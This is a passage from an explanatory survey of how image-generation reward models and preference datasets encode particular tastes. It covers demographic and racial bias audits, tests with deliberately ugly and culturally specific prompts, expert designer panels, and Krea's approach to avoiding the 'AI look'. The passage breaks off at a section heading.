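Wide curves pull the prediction towards 50%, so a doubtful label distorts the scores less. But a curve could be wide because of a careless label, a close choice or two groups with opposite tastes, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these causes.

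The developers also trained the same model on each older dataset separately, which helps show whether the datasets reflect the same preferences. A model trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of Pick-a-Pic choices, while models trained on HPDv2 or ImageReward predicted 64.4%. The gap was smaller on HPDv2's test set, where the model trained on HPDv2 predicted 82.3% of choices and the other two just over 80%. The datasets' standards overlap a good deal but aren't identical, though some of the gap may also come from their different pictures and prompts.

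The choice of reward model also affects the finished images. The developers trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different reward models. According to *HPSv3*, the copy trained with HPSv2 tended to add meaningless accessories and decorative lights, while the one trained with HPSv3 made more realistic pictures with natural colours and smooth lighting. The developers consider this an improvement, and users would probably agree for most prompts. But natural colours and smooth lighting are also aesthetic norms, and a poster artist might not want either of them.

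### One score for two groups

Suppose that raters compare two portraits, X and Y. Group A makes up 60% of the raters and chooses X 90% of the time. Group B makes up the other 40% and chooses Y 90% of the time. The share of all votes that go to X is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. If the generator originally produced X and Y equally often, the best model after preference training produces X with probability

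1 / (1 + exp(−0.32/β))

At β = 1, this is 58%, the same as the share of votes. At β = 0.1, it is about 96%. Members of group A then get the portrait they would have chosen 87% of the time, and members of group B 13%. If the generator knew which group a user belonged to, it could reach 90% for both.

This problem isn't visible in the pooled votes. A single group whose members were all nearly indifferent and chose X 58% of the time would produce exactly the same reward gap and trained generator. The two cases can be distinguished only when the same people judge several similar pairs. Someone who picks the X-like portrait once has an 84% chance of picking it the next time if there are two groups, but a 58% chance if there is one indifferent group.

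To model individual tastes, researchers need to know which choices came from the same person. Pick-a-Pic gives each user an anonymous number, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these numbers to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons. In HPDv2's training data, only one person ranked each group of images, so researchers can't compare two people's opinions of the same pair.

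Chen and colleagues prove a related inequality for aesthetic scores. If a model makes one prediction P for everyone and person i gives the score sᵢ, then

|P − average of sᵢ| ≤ average of |P − sᵢ|

A model's error on the group average is never larger than its average error on individuals, and it can be much smaller. In the portrait example, a prediction of 58% is exactly right for the pool but wrong by 32 points for group A and by 48 points for group B. A reward model can therefore predict pooled votes well and still predict hardly anyone's preferences accurately.

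Chen and colleagues also trained models on some groups and tested them on others, and found that averaging did not remove the differences between groups. Performance varied with who was in the training group. Individual differences were stronger for artworks than for photographs. Education was associated with the largest differences in taste, followed by experience with photography or art. The link with education matters for HPDv2 and ImageReward because most of their raters had been to college.

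A high-agreement filter like HPDv3's would nearly always discard the pair of portraits. Suppose the filter keeps a pair when at least eight of nine raters agree. If the nine raters are drawn at random from both groups, the pair survives about 6% of the time. If only members of group A happened to be recruited, it would survive 77% of the time, and the dataset would record a near-consensus in favour of X. High agreement after filtering therefore depends partly on which raters were recruited.

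One argument for discarding such pairs is that the majority's taste then doesn't override the minority's. But the reward model will still give different scores to portraits like X and Y. Those scores will be based on other pairs, on which people agreed, so nobody's opinion about the contested choice will constrain them.

### Whose taste the models match and whom they favour

None of the four datasets lets researchers compare raters by nationality, but other collections contain enough personal detail about their raters to test finished models. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 multimodal models, which read images as well as text, with 438 people who had rated 31,220 photographs. Each model assessed a picture's technical quality, its overall appeal and the emotion it evoked. Developers increasingly use such models as judges.

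When the prompt said nothing about the viewer, 17 of the 19 models came closest to women's answers on each task. On overall appeal, 17 also came closest to the answers of people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to those of people with a university education. Li and colleagues also tested seven models on artworks from LAPIS. Five came closest to the answers of European raters, and five to those of people with a bachelor's degree.

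On the emotion task, naming the viewer's gender in the prompt lowered the match with women's answers for 13 of the 15 models whose changes Li and colleagues list, and 17 of the 19 models then came closest to men's answers. Asking a model to answer as a woman is evidently an unreliable way to get women's answers.

These counts show which group came first, but its lead may be small. A model that rates nearly every picture as attractive will match whichever group gives the most high ratings, even if it can't predict which pictures that group prefers. So the results are good evidence that the models fit some groups better than others, but weaker evidence that they have learned the taste of young, educated women.

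*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined which people reward models favour in generated images. An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. The researchers chose starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise in small steps to raise the reward model's score, leaving the generator unchanged, and observed how the person in the picture changed.

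With HPSv2 as the reward, 89% of the pictures that started with a non-White person ended with one a classifier labelled White, compared with 76% for ImageReward. PickScore had a weaker effect on race but a stronger one on sexual content, raising the share of pictures flagged as explicit by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some explicit prompts and pictures remained in Pick-a-Pic after filtering, which may partly explain the effect on sexual content.

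Some of the shift towards White faces could be the generators returning to their usual output, since the researchers had to search for noise that produced non-White faces. But when they reversed the procedure and lowered the reward, the non-White faces mostly stayed non-White, which points to the reward models as a cause. In a separate test on matched sets of faces, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest".

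The raters may not be the main cause. CLIP, which wasn't trained on preference data, still turned 36% of the non-White faces White. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from a version of CLIP and now behave differently, so the preference data evidently matters. But their datasets differ in pictures and prompts as well as in raters, so the audit can't show how much of the difference comes from the raters' taste.

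Mingyang Xu, who is not one of ImageReward's developers, reached a different result in August 2026. Xu ran the same test with lightened and darkened skin on PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 as well as the LAION predictor, and included 54 generated faces along with the real ones. A demographic preference would raise the score when skin was changed in one direction and lower it in the other, whereas a preference for closeness to the original picture would lower it in both.

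On real faces, PickScore penalised changes in both directions, as the LAION predictor did. It penalised similar changes outside the skin about as much. ImageReward showed no clear pattern, and HPSv2 barely responded. PickScore also gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures, so "fidelity" only partly describes even PickScore's behaviour.

Generated faces gave misleading results. When the LAION predictor picked the best of four generated pictures, skin tone shifted about one level darker on the six-level scale that dermatologists use, but this effect vanished on real photographs. HPSv2's selections shifted towards darker skin on generated faces and slightly towards lighter skin on real ones.

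The two audits conflict most directly over ImageReward. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it strongly favours White faces, while Xu found no significant preference for lighter skin. HPSv2 also gave mixed results, favouring White people in one set of generated faces and darker skin in another. Both audits could be right, because perceived race also depends on facial features and hair, which Xu left unchanged. Xu also used only the neutral prompt "a photo", while Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts about occupations and character. Xu therefore concludes that the new results neither confirm nor refute the earlier ones.

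Xu's warning about generated faces still applies to Abdel Magid and colleagues, who used them. But in Xu's tests, generated faces exaggerated a preference for darker skin, so the same distortion would not explain a shift towards White faces. Researchers could settle much of the dispute by scoring real photographs under both kinds of prompt, showing people from different groups with the same pose, clothing and lighting.

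### Ten designers and nine criteria

All four preference datasets end with one verdict per comparison. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) instead collected separate verdicts from ten professional graphic designers. They lived in the United States, Portugal, Italy, France, Spain, Pakistan, Armenia and Jordan, and all worked mainly in English. The designers compared posters, logos, flyers and other designs from four image generators released between December 2025 and February 2026.

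One group of five designers judged looks, and the other judged how well each design followed its written description. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. For each prompt, five designers compared all six pairs of the four designs. The first column below shows the chance that two designers prefer the same design, calculated from the published rank correlations. The second shows how often HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, matched the designers' majority. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

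| Criterion | Two designers agree | HPSv2.1 matches the majority |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looks: overall preference | 58% | 56% |
| Looks: mood and tone | 57% | 59% |
| Looks: visual hierarchy | 56% | 49% |
| Looks: colour harmony | 55% | 57% |
| Looks: typography | 56% | 50% |
| Description: overall preference | 58% | 58% |
| Description: colour accuracy | 57% | 54% |
| Description: spatial accuracy | 59% | 52% |
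| Description: typography | 61% | 53% |

The designers agreed most about whether the requested text was present and correct, which anyone can check against the brief, and least about whether the colours went well together. A single overall verdict hides this difference. Because the reward gap grows with agreement, a model trained on overall choices would tend to reward correct text more strongly than good colour, even if designers cared equally about both. HPSv2.1's average of 54.3% also hides differences between criteria, since the model did somewhat better than guessing on mood and colour but no better than guessing on visual hierarchy or the craft of the typography. TASTE can't show how a designer trades one quality against another, because the criteria used different prompts.

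The expert designers often disagreed, splitting three to two on 46.6% of pairs and agreeing unanimously on only 17.3%. On average, a designer sided with the majority 74.1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a ceiling for a model that imitates the panel, but each designer's own vote helps determine the majority, which raises the figure. Five people choosing at random would average about 69% on the same measure, so the designers' shared taste is much weaker than 74.1% suggests.

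Two designers agreed on about 58% of all pairs, compared with about 65% for HPDv2's raters on pictures from that dataset's four best generators. Zhu and colleagues conclude that judging design is more like ranking films or sushi than judging the quality of photographs. The newer generators may also be more similar in quality, which would lower agreement among any raters.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the designers shared a weak common taste and differed mainly through individual noise, rather than forming opposing camps. They looked for cycles, in which a majority prefers design 1 to design 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Cycles were no more common than chance would predict, and for four criteria they were clearly rarer.

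But two camps need not produce any cycles. If three designers rank the designs 1, 2, 3, 4 and two rank them 4, 3, 2, 1, the larger camp wins every comparison and the majority's ranking is consistent. In the portrait example, group A likewise outvotes group B each time. A more direct test would check whether the same designers agree with each other across many prompts. The released data allows this because it gives each designer an anonymous label, which ImageReward's public release does not do for its raters. In the group that judged looks, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria. That designer may have been less consistent than the others, or may have had a taste that nobody else on the panel of five shared.

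## Image generators asked for ugly pictures and for non-Western art

A default that follows majority taste matters less if users can get something else by asking, such as a blurred photograph or an ink landscape. Researchers have tested such requests. Some asked for pictures that most people would call ugly, and others asked for food, ceremonies, clothing and art from many countries.

### Three hundred requests for bad pictures

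An anti-aesthetic prompt asks for unconventional qualities, such as blur, clashing colours or distress. Artists often want these qualities, as when the Dadaists used ugliness to confront the First World War. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether generators follow such prompts and whether reward models take them into account when scoring images.

Guo and colleagues started with 300 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. They took 12 qualities, including lighting, colour, detail and emotion, from the labelling guidelines for VisionReward, an image reward model. Those guidelines describe what a bad picture looks like on each quality. The researchers picked two to four qualities at random for each caption, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a model that reads text and images, rewrote the caption to request a picture that was bad on those qualities.

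Ten generators each made two pictures per caption, one from the original and one from the anti-aesthetic version. Guo and colleagues then gave reward models both pictures along with the anti-aesthetic prompt and checked which scored higher. When the prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture, the reward model HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched the prompt and 11.56 to the one made from the original caption.

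| Model | Preference training | Correct picture scored higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% | 0.89 |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% | 0.71 |
| HPS (first version) | Yes | 83.5% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% | 0.71 |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% | 0.39 |

BLIP-L and CLIP-L only measure how well a picture matches a text. Both did well, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the prompts weren't too complicated and that preference training caused the other models' errors. That argument is strongest for ImageReward, PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1, whose developers started from versions of BLIP or CLIP. HPSv3's developers started from a different kind of model, so its gap to BLIP-L could have other causes.

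The percentages also look better than they are, because the anti-aesthetic picture was nearly always the right answer. Guo and colleagues don't report how often, but it can be worked out from the F1 score, another measure they give for each model. If T is the share of all pairs in which a model correctly chose the anti-aesthetic picture, and a is its accuracy, then

F1 = 2T / (2T + 1 − a), so T = F1 × (1 − a) / (2 × (1 − F1))

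CLIP-L's accuracy of 0.913 and F1 of 0.954 imply that it correctly chose the anti-aesthetic picture in about 90% of pairs. That picture was therefore the right answer in at least nine pairs out of ten, and a model that always chose it would have beaten PickScore without using the prompt. BLIP-L's accuracy and F1 imply a much more even split, with the anti-aesthetic picture right in at most 64% of pairs, so one of those two figures is probably wrong.

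HPSv3's result is still striking, since random guessing would give 50%. The last column of the table is a better guide to the other models. It gives the chance that a model favors the anti-aesthetic picture more strongly in a pair where that picture is right than in a pair where it is wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 regardless of how many pairs there are of each kind. By this measure, HPSv2.1 was close to guessing, and PickScore and ImageReward did moderately well. These figures are uncertain because there are so few pairs where the anti-aesthetic picture is wrong.

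Qwen3-VL, which wrote the prompts, also produced the answer key. Human raters largely agreed with the key, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). GPT-5 matched it on 85% of pairs, and would probably have matched it on more if the researchers hadn't counted GPT-5's ties as votes for the ordinary picture. Some of the answers are debatable, but probably too few to explain HPSv3's 38%.

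HPSv3 finds pictures that people like, as its developers intended, so Guo and colleagues don't regard the low scores as a malfunction. Using its score to train a generator causes problems when the generator is also supposed to follow instructions.

### Generators before and after preference training

The next table shows the average HPSv3 score of each generator's pictures, measured against the original caption in both columns. HPSv3 is used here as a measure of conventional appeal, so a low score in the last column suggests that the generator followed the user's request.

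| Generator | Further training | Ordinary prompt | Anti-aesthetic prompt |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Flux Dev | None | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | One company's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | None | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | Aesthetic preference | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 11.7 | 6.5 |
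| The same, GenEval version | Following prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| The same, PickScore version | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Unknown | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux is the clearest case because it is Flux Dev with extra preference training. Its attempts at ugly pictures scored higher than Flux Dev's ordinary pictures. In about 64% of cases, Qwen3-VL judged that DanceFlux's attempt at an ugly picture fit the request no better than its ordinary picture.

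The PickScore version of Stable Diffusion made anti-aesthetic pictures that were much more conventionally appealing than the base model's. But with both models, the anti-aesthetic pictures fitted the request better than the ordinary ones about equally often (p = 0.57). Any slight advantage counted as a better fit, so this measure would not penalize a generator that made a picture only a little blurred when the user wanted it very blurred. Playground and DanceFlux did significantly worse than their base models on both measures.

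Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Flux Krea, which the company Krea trained on its own taste, moved further from the default than Flux Dev did. But Krea started from a rawer version of the model, so the flexibility may come from that version rather than from Krea's choice of data.

Google's Nano Banana makes polished pictures by default but can still make ugly ones on request. Its ordinary pictures scored about as high as Flux Dev's, and its anti-aesthetic ones scored lower than any other generator's. The anti-aesthetic pictures still showed the main content of the prompt, scoring 0.96 on BLIP compared with 0.81 for DanceFlux. Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-Image is also good at both kinds of picture. Neither company has explained how its generator does this.

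The experiment measures how closely image generators follow prompts, so Nano Banana could follow all 300 and still make dull Expressionist paintings. Qwen3-VL wrote the prompts from random combinations of faults, whereas an artist who asks for blur usually has a reason.

### Sad faces, old photographs and paintings

Guo and colleagues tested emotion separately. They used Nano Banana to generate pictures of happy people, then to make the people look angry, fearful or sad while keeping the rest of the scene as similar as possible. Given a prompt that named the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

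In every pair, the unhappy picture was an edited version of the happy one. HPSv3 may therefore have given the unhappy pictures lower scores for traces of editing as well as for the emotion. This is plausible because PickScore and the LAION predictor both gave altered photographs lower scores in Xu's tests of skin tone.

A second test avoids the problem because it involves no editing. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts and added one of four emotions to each. BLIP scored how clearly each face showed the requested emotion, from 0 to 1. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for all four. DanceFlux's extra training raised the score for happiness to 0.61 but lowered the scores for anger to 0.27, fear to 0.33 and sadness to 0.36. Nano Banana scored higher for anger (0.84) than for happiness (0.60).

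For photographs, the researchers used AVA, the contest collection that supplied much of the LAION predictor's training data. A language model picked out 2,928 pictures that seemed deliberately blurred, grainy, badly exposed or otherwise unconventional. It wrote two captions for each, one with the unusual style and one without, and an image generator made a clean picture from the caption without it. HPSv3 then scored both pictures against the caption that included the unusual style. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher where the photograph imitated worn or damaged film. Some of that gap may come from comparing contest entries from 2012 or earlier with the output of a modern generator. Scoring ordinary AVA photographs the same way would show how much.

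The final test used about 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS art collection. Their average HPSv3 score was 5.86, which would have placed tenth of 12 on the August 2025 HPSv3 leaderboard, below most modern image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while AI images considered highly aesthetic typically score between 10 and 15. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so Guo and colleagues argue that reward models can recognize what such works depict but give them lower scores because of their style.

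The ranking is a loose comparison because the generators on the leaderboard were given different prompts. HPSv3's developers also treated real photographs as the upper end of quality, and few of these paintings look like photographs. A low score for *The Scream* does little harm by itself, but a generator trained on these scores would receive less reward for painting like Munch.

### Reversed alignment

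Developers align a model with an average preference, and Guo and colleagues think people who use the model then become aligned with that preference themselves, which they call "reversed alignment." A user who asks for a harsh picture and keeps getting a pretty one may settle for it or come to think the original idea was wrong.

They connect this with value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for a simple measure replacing a rich value in people's thinking. Someone who takes up walking for health and pleasure may end up chasing a step count. Similarly, a developer who set out to make beautiful pictures may end up chasing a reward score.

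The experiments show that some generators override explicit requests, but Guo and colleagues did not follow any users to see whether their taste changed. Users might also switch to another generator. To test whether taste changes, researchers could give two groups of artists the same tasks, one group using DanceFlux and the other Flux Dev, then compare what the artists ask for and choose after several weeks.

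Guo and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that most of these requests describe technical faults. They reply that only lack of clarity might count as a fault, and that even blur can convey movement or feeling. The second is that a product should please most of its users. They accept that a system may reasonably favour general preferences by default, but object when it fails to follow explicit requests.

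That leaves less disagreement than the paper suggests when it ends by calling current practice "aesthetic authoritarianism". Someone who types only "a cat on a sofa" has little reason to object to a pleasant picture. A developer could defend DanceFlux by arguing that few people want ugly pictures and that serving those people would make everyone else's pictures worse. Nano Banana's scores are good evidence against the second claim.

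### Dishes, dumplings and weddings

Requests for things from a particular culture instead test whether a generator has learned what those things look like. A picture of Ghanaian food can still be polished, but it has to show the dish correctly. Three collections of prompts test this with raters from the countries concerned.

*Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) introduced CUBE, whose 1,000 prompts each name one well-known dish, landmark or work of art, with "art" including clothing, performing arts and styles of painting. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used 300 items from Wikimedia, 50 each for food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) used 983 everyday scenes involving family, religion, greetings, etiquette or important dates.

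| | CUBE | CuRe | CulturalFrames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 8 | 64 | 10 |
| Raters | Three per country | Three per country | Three per image, at least 25 per country |
| Main question for raters | Does it match the description? | Could you find this in your country? | Does it show what the prompt states and implies? |
| Generators that people judged | Imagen 2, SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1, Imagen 3, GPT-Image |

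In CUBE, raters scored on a scale of 1 to 5 how well each picture matched its description. For art, Google's Imagen 2 averaged 4.2 in Italy, 3.7 in France, 3.5 in India, 3.3 in the United States, 2.9 in Brazil, 2.8 in Japan, 2.5 in Turkey and 2.1 in Nigeria. Western countries didn't always score higher, since India beat the United States for art and Nigeria beat Italy for food.

The raters also scored realism, which Kannen and colleagues define as similarity to a real photograph. This makes sense for a picture of sushi but is an odd way to judge a style of painting. Among Imagen 2's pictures of art from different countries, those of American art scored lowest for realism, at 1.3. Kannen and colleagues warn that raters in different countries may have different standards for realism, so these scores are hard to compare.

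CUBE also measures what generators produce by default when a prompt names only a broad category, such as tourist landmarks. Kannen and colleagues generated eight pictures at a time, and software matched each picture to the most similar item and its country. They then calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many different countries appear. If pᵢ is the share of pictures from country i, the standard version reduces to

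Vendi score = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Kannen and colleagues score a set of pictures by the variety of countries it represents. Eight pictures from one country score 1, four French and four Italian pictures score 2, and eight pictures from eight countries score 8. They then divide the score by the number of pictures. For art, Imagen 2 averaged 0.42, or about 3.4 countries per eight pictures, and a model called Realistic Vision averaged 0.23, or about 1.8.

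The final cultural diversity score is this figure multiplied by the pictures' average HPSv2 score, which brings one group's taste back into the measure. A generator that drew art from eight countries in styles HPSv2 rates low would get a lower diversity score than one that drew art from the same eight in styles it rates high.

CuRe shows how much detail a user may need to supply. When the prompt was only "banku", the name of a Ghanaian dumpling, an image generator drew a bank. It drew a man when the prompt added Ghana. It drew dumplings once the prompt included the word "dumpling", but a Ghanaian rater said they looked generic. Extra detail doesn't always help. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 kept drawing the jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, incorrectly however much the prompt explained.

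The reward models from the previous section are poor substitutes for the raters here. PickScore and HPSv2 scores had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.24 with raters' views on whether they could find the pictured item in their country, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The correlation was higher, at 0.33 to 0.45, with raters' views on how closely the picture resembled real photographs of the item.

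Nayak and colleagues studied whether generated pictures include details that a prompt implies but doesn't state. A request for a Hindu couple exchanging vows doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire, but many Indians would expect to see both. Raters scored how well each picture matched its prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1, and they gave less than 1 in 44% of cases. In 68% of those cases a stated detail was missing or wrong, and in 49% an implied one was (some pictures had both problems). GPT-Image averaged 0.85, Imagen 3 0.79, Stable Diffusion 0.66 and FLUX.1 0.63.

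Raters in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil mostly complained about details stated in the prompt. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly complained about details the prompt only implied, such as missing rituals, dress or local settings. Users there probably have to spell out more of what they want.

Adding explicit cultural details to prompts may help. Nayak and colleagues took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country and had a language model add the missing people, objects and settings. The average score of FLUX.1's pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4. However, GPT-4o assigned the scores, and its ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.30, compared with 0.38 between two people). *Where Culture Fades* (2025) also argues that generators often have the cultural knowledge but that plain prompts don't activate it.

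The newest generator that people judged in the three collections is GPT-Image, from 2025, so the scores may understate what current systems can do. Newer systems don't necessarily produce more varied pictures by default. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had four generators each make 50 pictures per prompt, using prompts such as "a successful person". They counted the situations shown, giving little weight to rare ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium averaged 5.3 situations per prompt, while FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged between 2.7 and 3.1. In 63% of the pictures of success, a man in a suit sat at an office desk.

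Adding a description of a different scene broadened the results. Nano Banana, officially named Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, followed anti-aesthetic prompts best but also has one of the narrower defaults.

### Painting by a tradition's own standards

CUBE and CuRe mainly test whether a generator shows the right objects, and CulturalFrames tests objects and social customs. A generator could do well on all three by making glossy, well-lit photographs that get these details right, without being able to make art by a tradition's standards. A miniature of a woman on a bicycle can follow the Mughal approach to composition, line and storytelling, even though Mughal painters never saw bicycles. A photorealistic picture of a Mughal court doesn't follow that approach, even if every object in it is right.

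Few studies have tested image generators against the standards of non-Western art. *Biases in Generative Art* (Srinivasan and Uchino, 2021) examined art-making AI through art history, but the only non-Western form it could include was ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock tradition, because so few applications covered any other. There is now a more detailed test for Chinese painting, but comparable studies of Persian miniatures or Indigenous art are hard to find.

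*HanMoVLM* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to judge Chinese paintings. The model first classifies each painting as a landscape, flower-and-bird or figure painting, because each genre has its own criteria. A good landscape may combine several viewpoints, and its blank areas should help create a sense of space. In a figure painting, a lifelike spirit matters more than an exact likeness. The model then assesses three things in turn: brush and ink, spirit resonance (whether the picture feels alive and flows as a whole) and artistic conception (the world or mood it evokes).

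Under the written instructions, the judge should not give a picture high marks merely for being refined, neat or decorative. It should credit the liveliness of imperfect brushstrokes and treat mechanical tidiness with caution. A reward model that favours clean, finished pictures could easily do the opposite.

Yang and colleagues asked 43 researchers with backgrounds in Chinese painting to rank generated pictures, and compared the result with several models' rankings. The published figures are consistent with 22 sets of four pictures. The table converts the reported rank correlations into the share of pairs of pictures that each model put in the same order as the researchers, which would be 50% for random guessing.

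| Model | Pairs in the researchers' order | Sets with the same favourite |
|---|---:|---:|
| HanMoVLM | 88% | 18 of 22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 56% | 6 of 22 |
| PickScore | 55% | 9 of 22 |
| HPSv2.1 | 42% | 8 of 22 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 37% | 1 of 22 |

There are too few sets to distinguish PickScore's and GPT-5.1's results from guessing. The aesthetic predictor chose the researchers' favourite once, while guessing would have chosen it five or six times, so it may be biased against what they value. HPSv2.1 also did little better than guessing with the graphic designers in *TASTE*, so part of its trouble may be with experts in general rather than with Chinese painting.

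HanMoVLM's standard is open to question too. Yang and colleagues based the training scores for real paintings on auction valuations, which also reflect fame and rarity. Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded the AI-generated pictures, and people reviewed the grades. AI-generated pictures could score at most 3 out of 5, which was the lowest score a real painting could get.

They then used HanMoVLM to compare four generators. Nano Banana scored about two points higher than GPT-Image-1.5, Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image. No human panel checked that ranking, and HanMoVLM's training data included pictures from both Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1.5. Yang and colleagues think even the best generators fall short of authentic Chinese painting, partly because they mix in Western realism.

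People who assessed pictures for *InkIdeator* (2026), a tool for Chinese-style design, made similar complaints. One found the colours of a picture too heavy, like "a Western color scheme", and another thought that a prominent face made a picture look more like an illustration. Supplying a Chinese painting along with the written prompt brought the style closer to the tradition, which suggests that a generator may be able to work in a style that words alone don't bring out. One picture made this way had the right style but left out the birds it was supposed to include, whereas a cultural benchmark would usually reward the right content in the wrong style.

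*Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops with more than 200 participants, including artists and other cultural practitioners. Prompts for Mughal miniatures often produced a generic Indian royal court, with symmetrical palaces and ornate clothes. Participants found that the images lacked the dense storytelling and layered symbolism of real miniatures. Images of folk art and embroidery likewise lost regional differences and the texture of the materials.

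Participants then fine-tuned image models on pictures they had collected themselves. They used these models to make miniatures of women cycling and protesting in New Delhi, and versions of the Lascaux cave paintings that were closer to the originals in texture and animal forms. The improvement is plausible but unmeasured, since Prasad and colleagues report no ratings, and one of them works for Gooey.AI, the company whose tools the workshops used. The results also don't show whether the original models lacked the style or only needed a better prompt, because fine-tuning could fix either problem.

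Image generators can also add unwanted polish when they imitate Western artists. For *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), contemporary artists assessed ChatGPT's imitations of their own work. The Romanian artist Ion Grigorescu had deliberately left his painting *Măriuca* unresolved because the idea and the emotion mattered more to him than perfect form. He complained that ChatGPT's versions "look like the Munich Academy of Art from 1900".

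## How Krea and Midjourney define a good image

The preference datasets in the previous sections mostly aim to capture what people in general like, but two image companies set their standards differently. Krea, a small company in San Francisco, trains its models on pictures its own team selects and choices the team makes. Midjourney asks its users which pictures they find more beautiful, and lets them build profiles that adapt the model's style to their own taste.

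### FLUX.1 Krea and the "AI look"

Many AI-generated pictures have shiny surfaces, waxy skin, soft textures, oversaturated colours and heavily blurred backgrounds, a combination often called the "AI look". On 31 July 2025, Krea and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, released FLUX.1 Krea, an open model designed to avoid it. The announcement, which appears in The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*, promised "no blown-out highlights, just natural detail".

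Krea thought developers had caused the AI look by focusing on correct fingers, legible text and benchmark scores, and by relying on the same few aesthetic models. It complained that LAION's predictor favours women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. The captions that Taylor and colleagues studied partly support the complaint about women.

Krea mainly argued that averaged preferences satisfy nobody. It gave the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model could learn either taste well, but one trained on both users' votes would please neither.

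The formulas from the first section show how this could happen. Suppose that the two users also see a glossy, pleasant picture, and that their tastes correspond to these invented scores:

| | Fashion photograph | Minimalist drawing | Glossy picture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fashion enthusiast | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimalist | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the fashion enthusiast picks the glossy picture over the fashion photograph 27% of the time, and the minimalist does so 88% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of user, the glossy picture gets 57.5% of the votes against the photograph and the same share against the drawing, so its reward is about 0.3 higher than either of theirs. If the generator started out making all three equally often, at β = 0.1 it would end up making the glossy picture 91% of the time, although that picture is nobody's favourite. If it were trained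 on the fashion enthusiast's votes alone, it would make the fashion photograph more than 99.9% of the time.

The argument holds only if some picture is acceptable to both groups. Otherwise the larger group gets its way, as in the earlier example of the two portraits. Krea limits its argument to aesthetics. It accepts that large and varied data helps with text, anatomy and following the prompt, where there is a right answer.

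Krea started from a version of FLUX that had not yet acquired the AI look. According to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, the team fine-tuned it on fewer than a million images that met its standards, including some from an earlier Krea model. The team then used preference data from internal raters who understood its goals. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* explains that the resulting loss of variety was intentional, because pretraining should cover as many styles as possible and later training should narrow the output to a distinctive one.

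Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea* describes the model as "opinionated", but also says that it surprises users with diverse images. These descriptions could both be accurate if the model's style is narrower than that of the model it started from, but less predictable than its competitors' styles. Guo and colleagues found that the model followed anti-aesthetic prompts better than Flux Dev did.

Black Forest Labs reports that people liked FLUX.1 Krea more than earlier open models and about as much as the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro]. This complicates the simplest version of Krea's argument, because a model tuned to a few people's taste did well with raters outside the team. Perhaps most people never wanted the AI look, and developers produced it by training on scores that measured preferences badly. If so, measuring average taste better would also have reduced it.

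### What Krea 2 learned from

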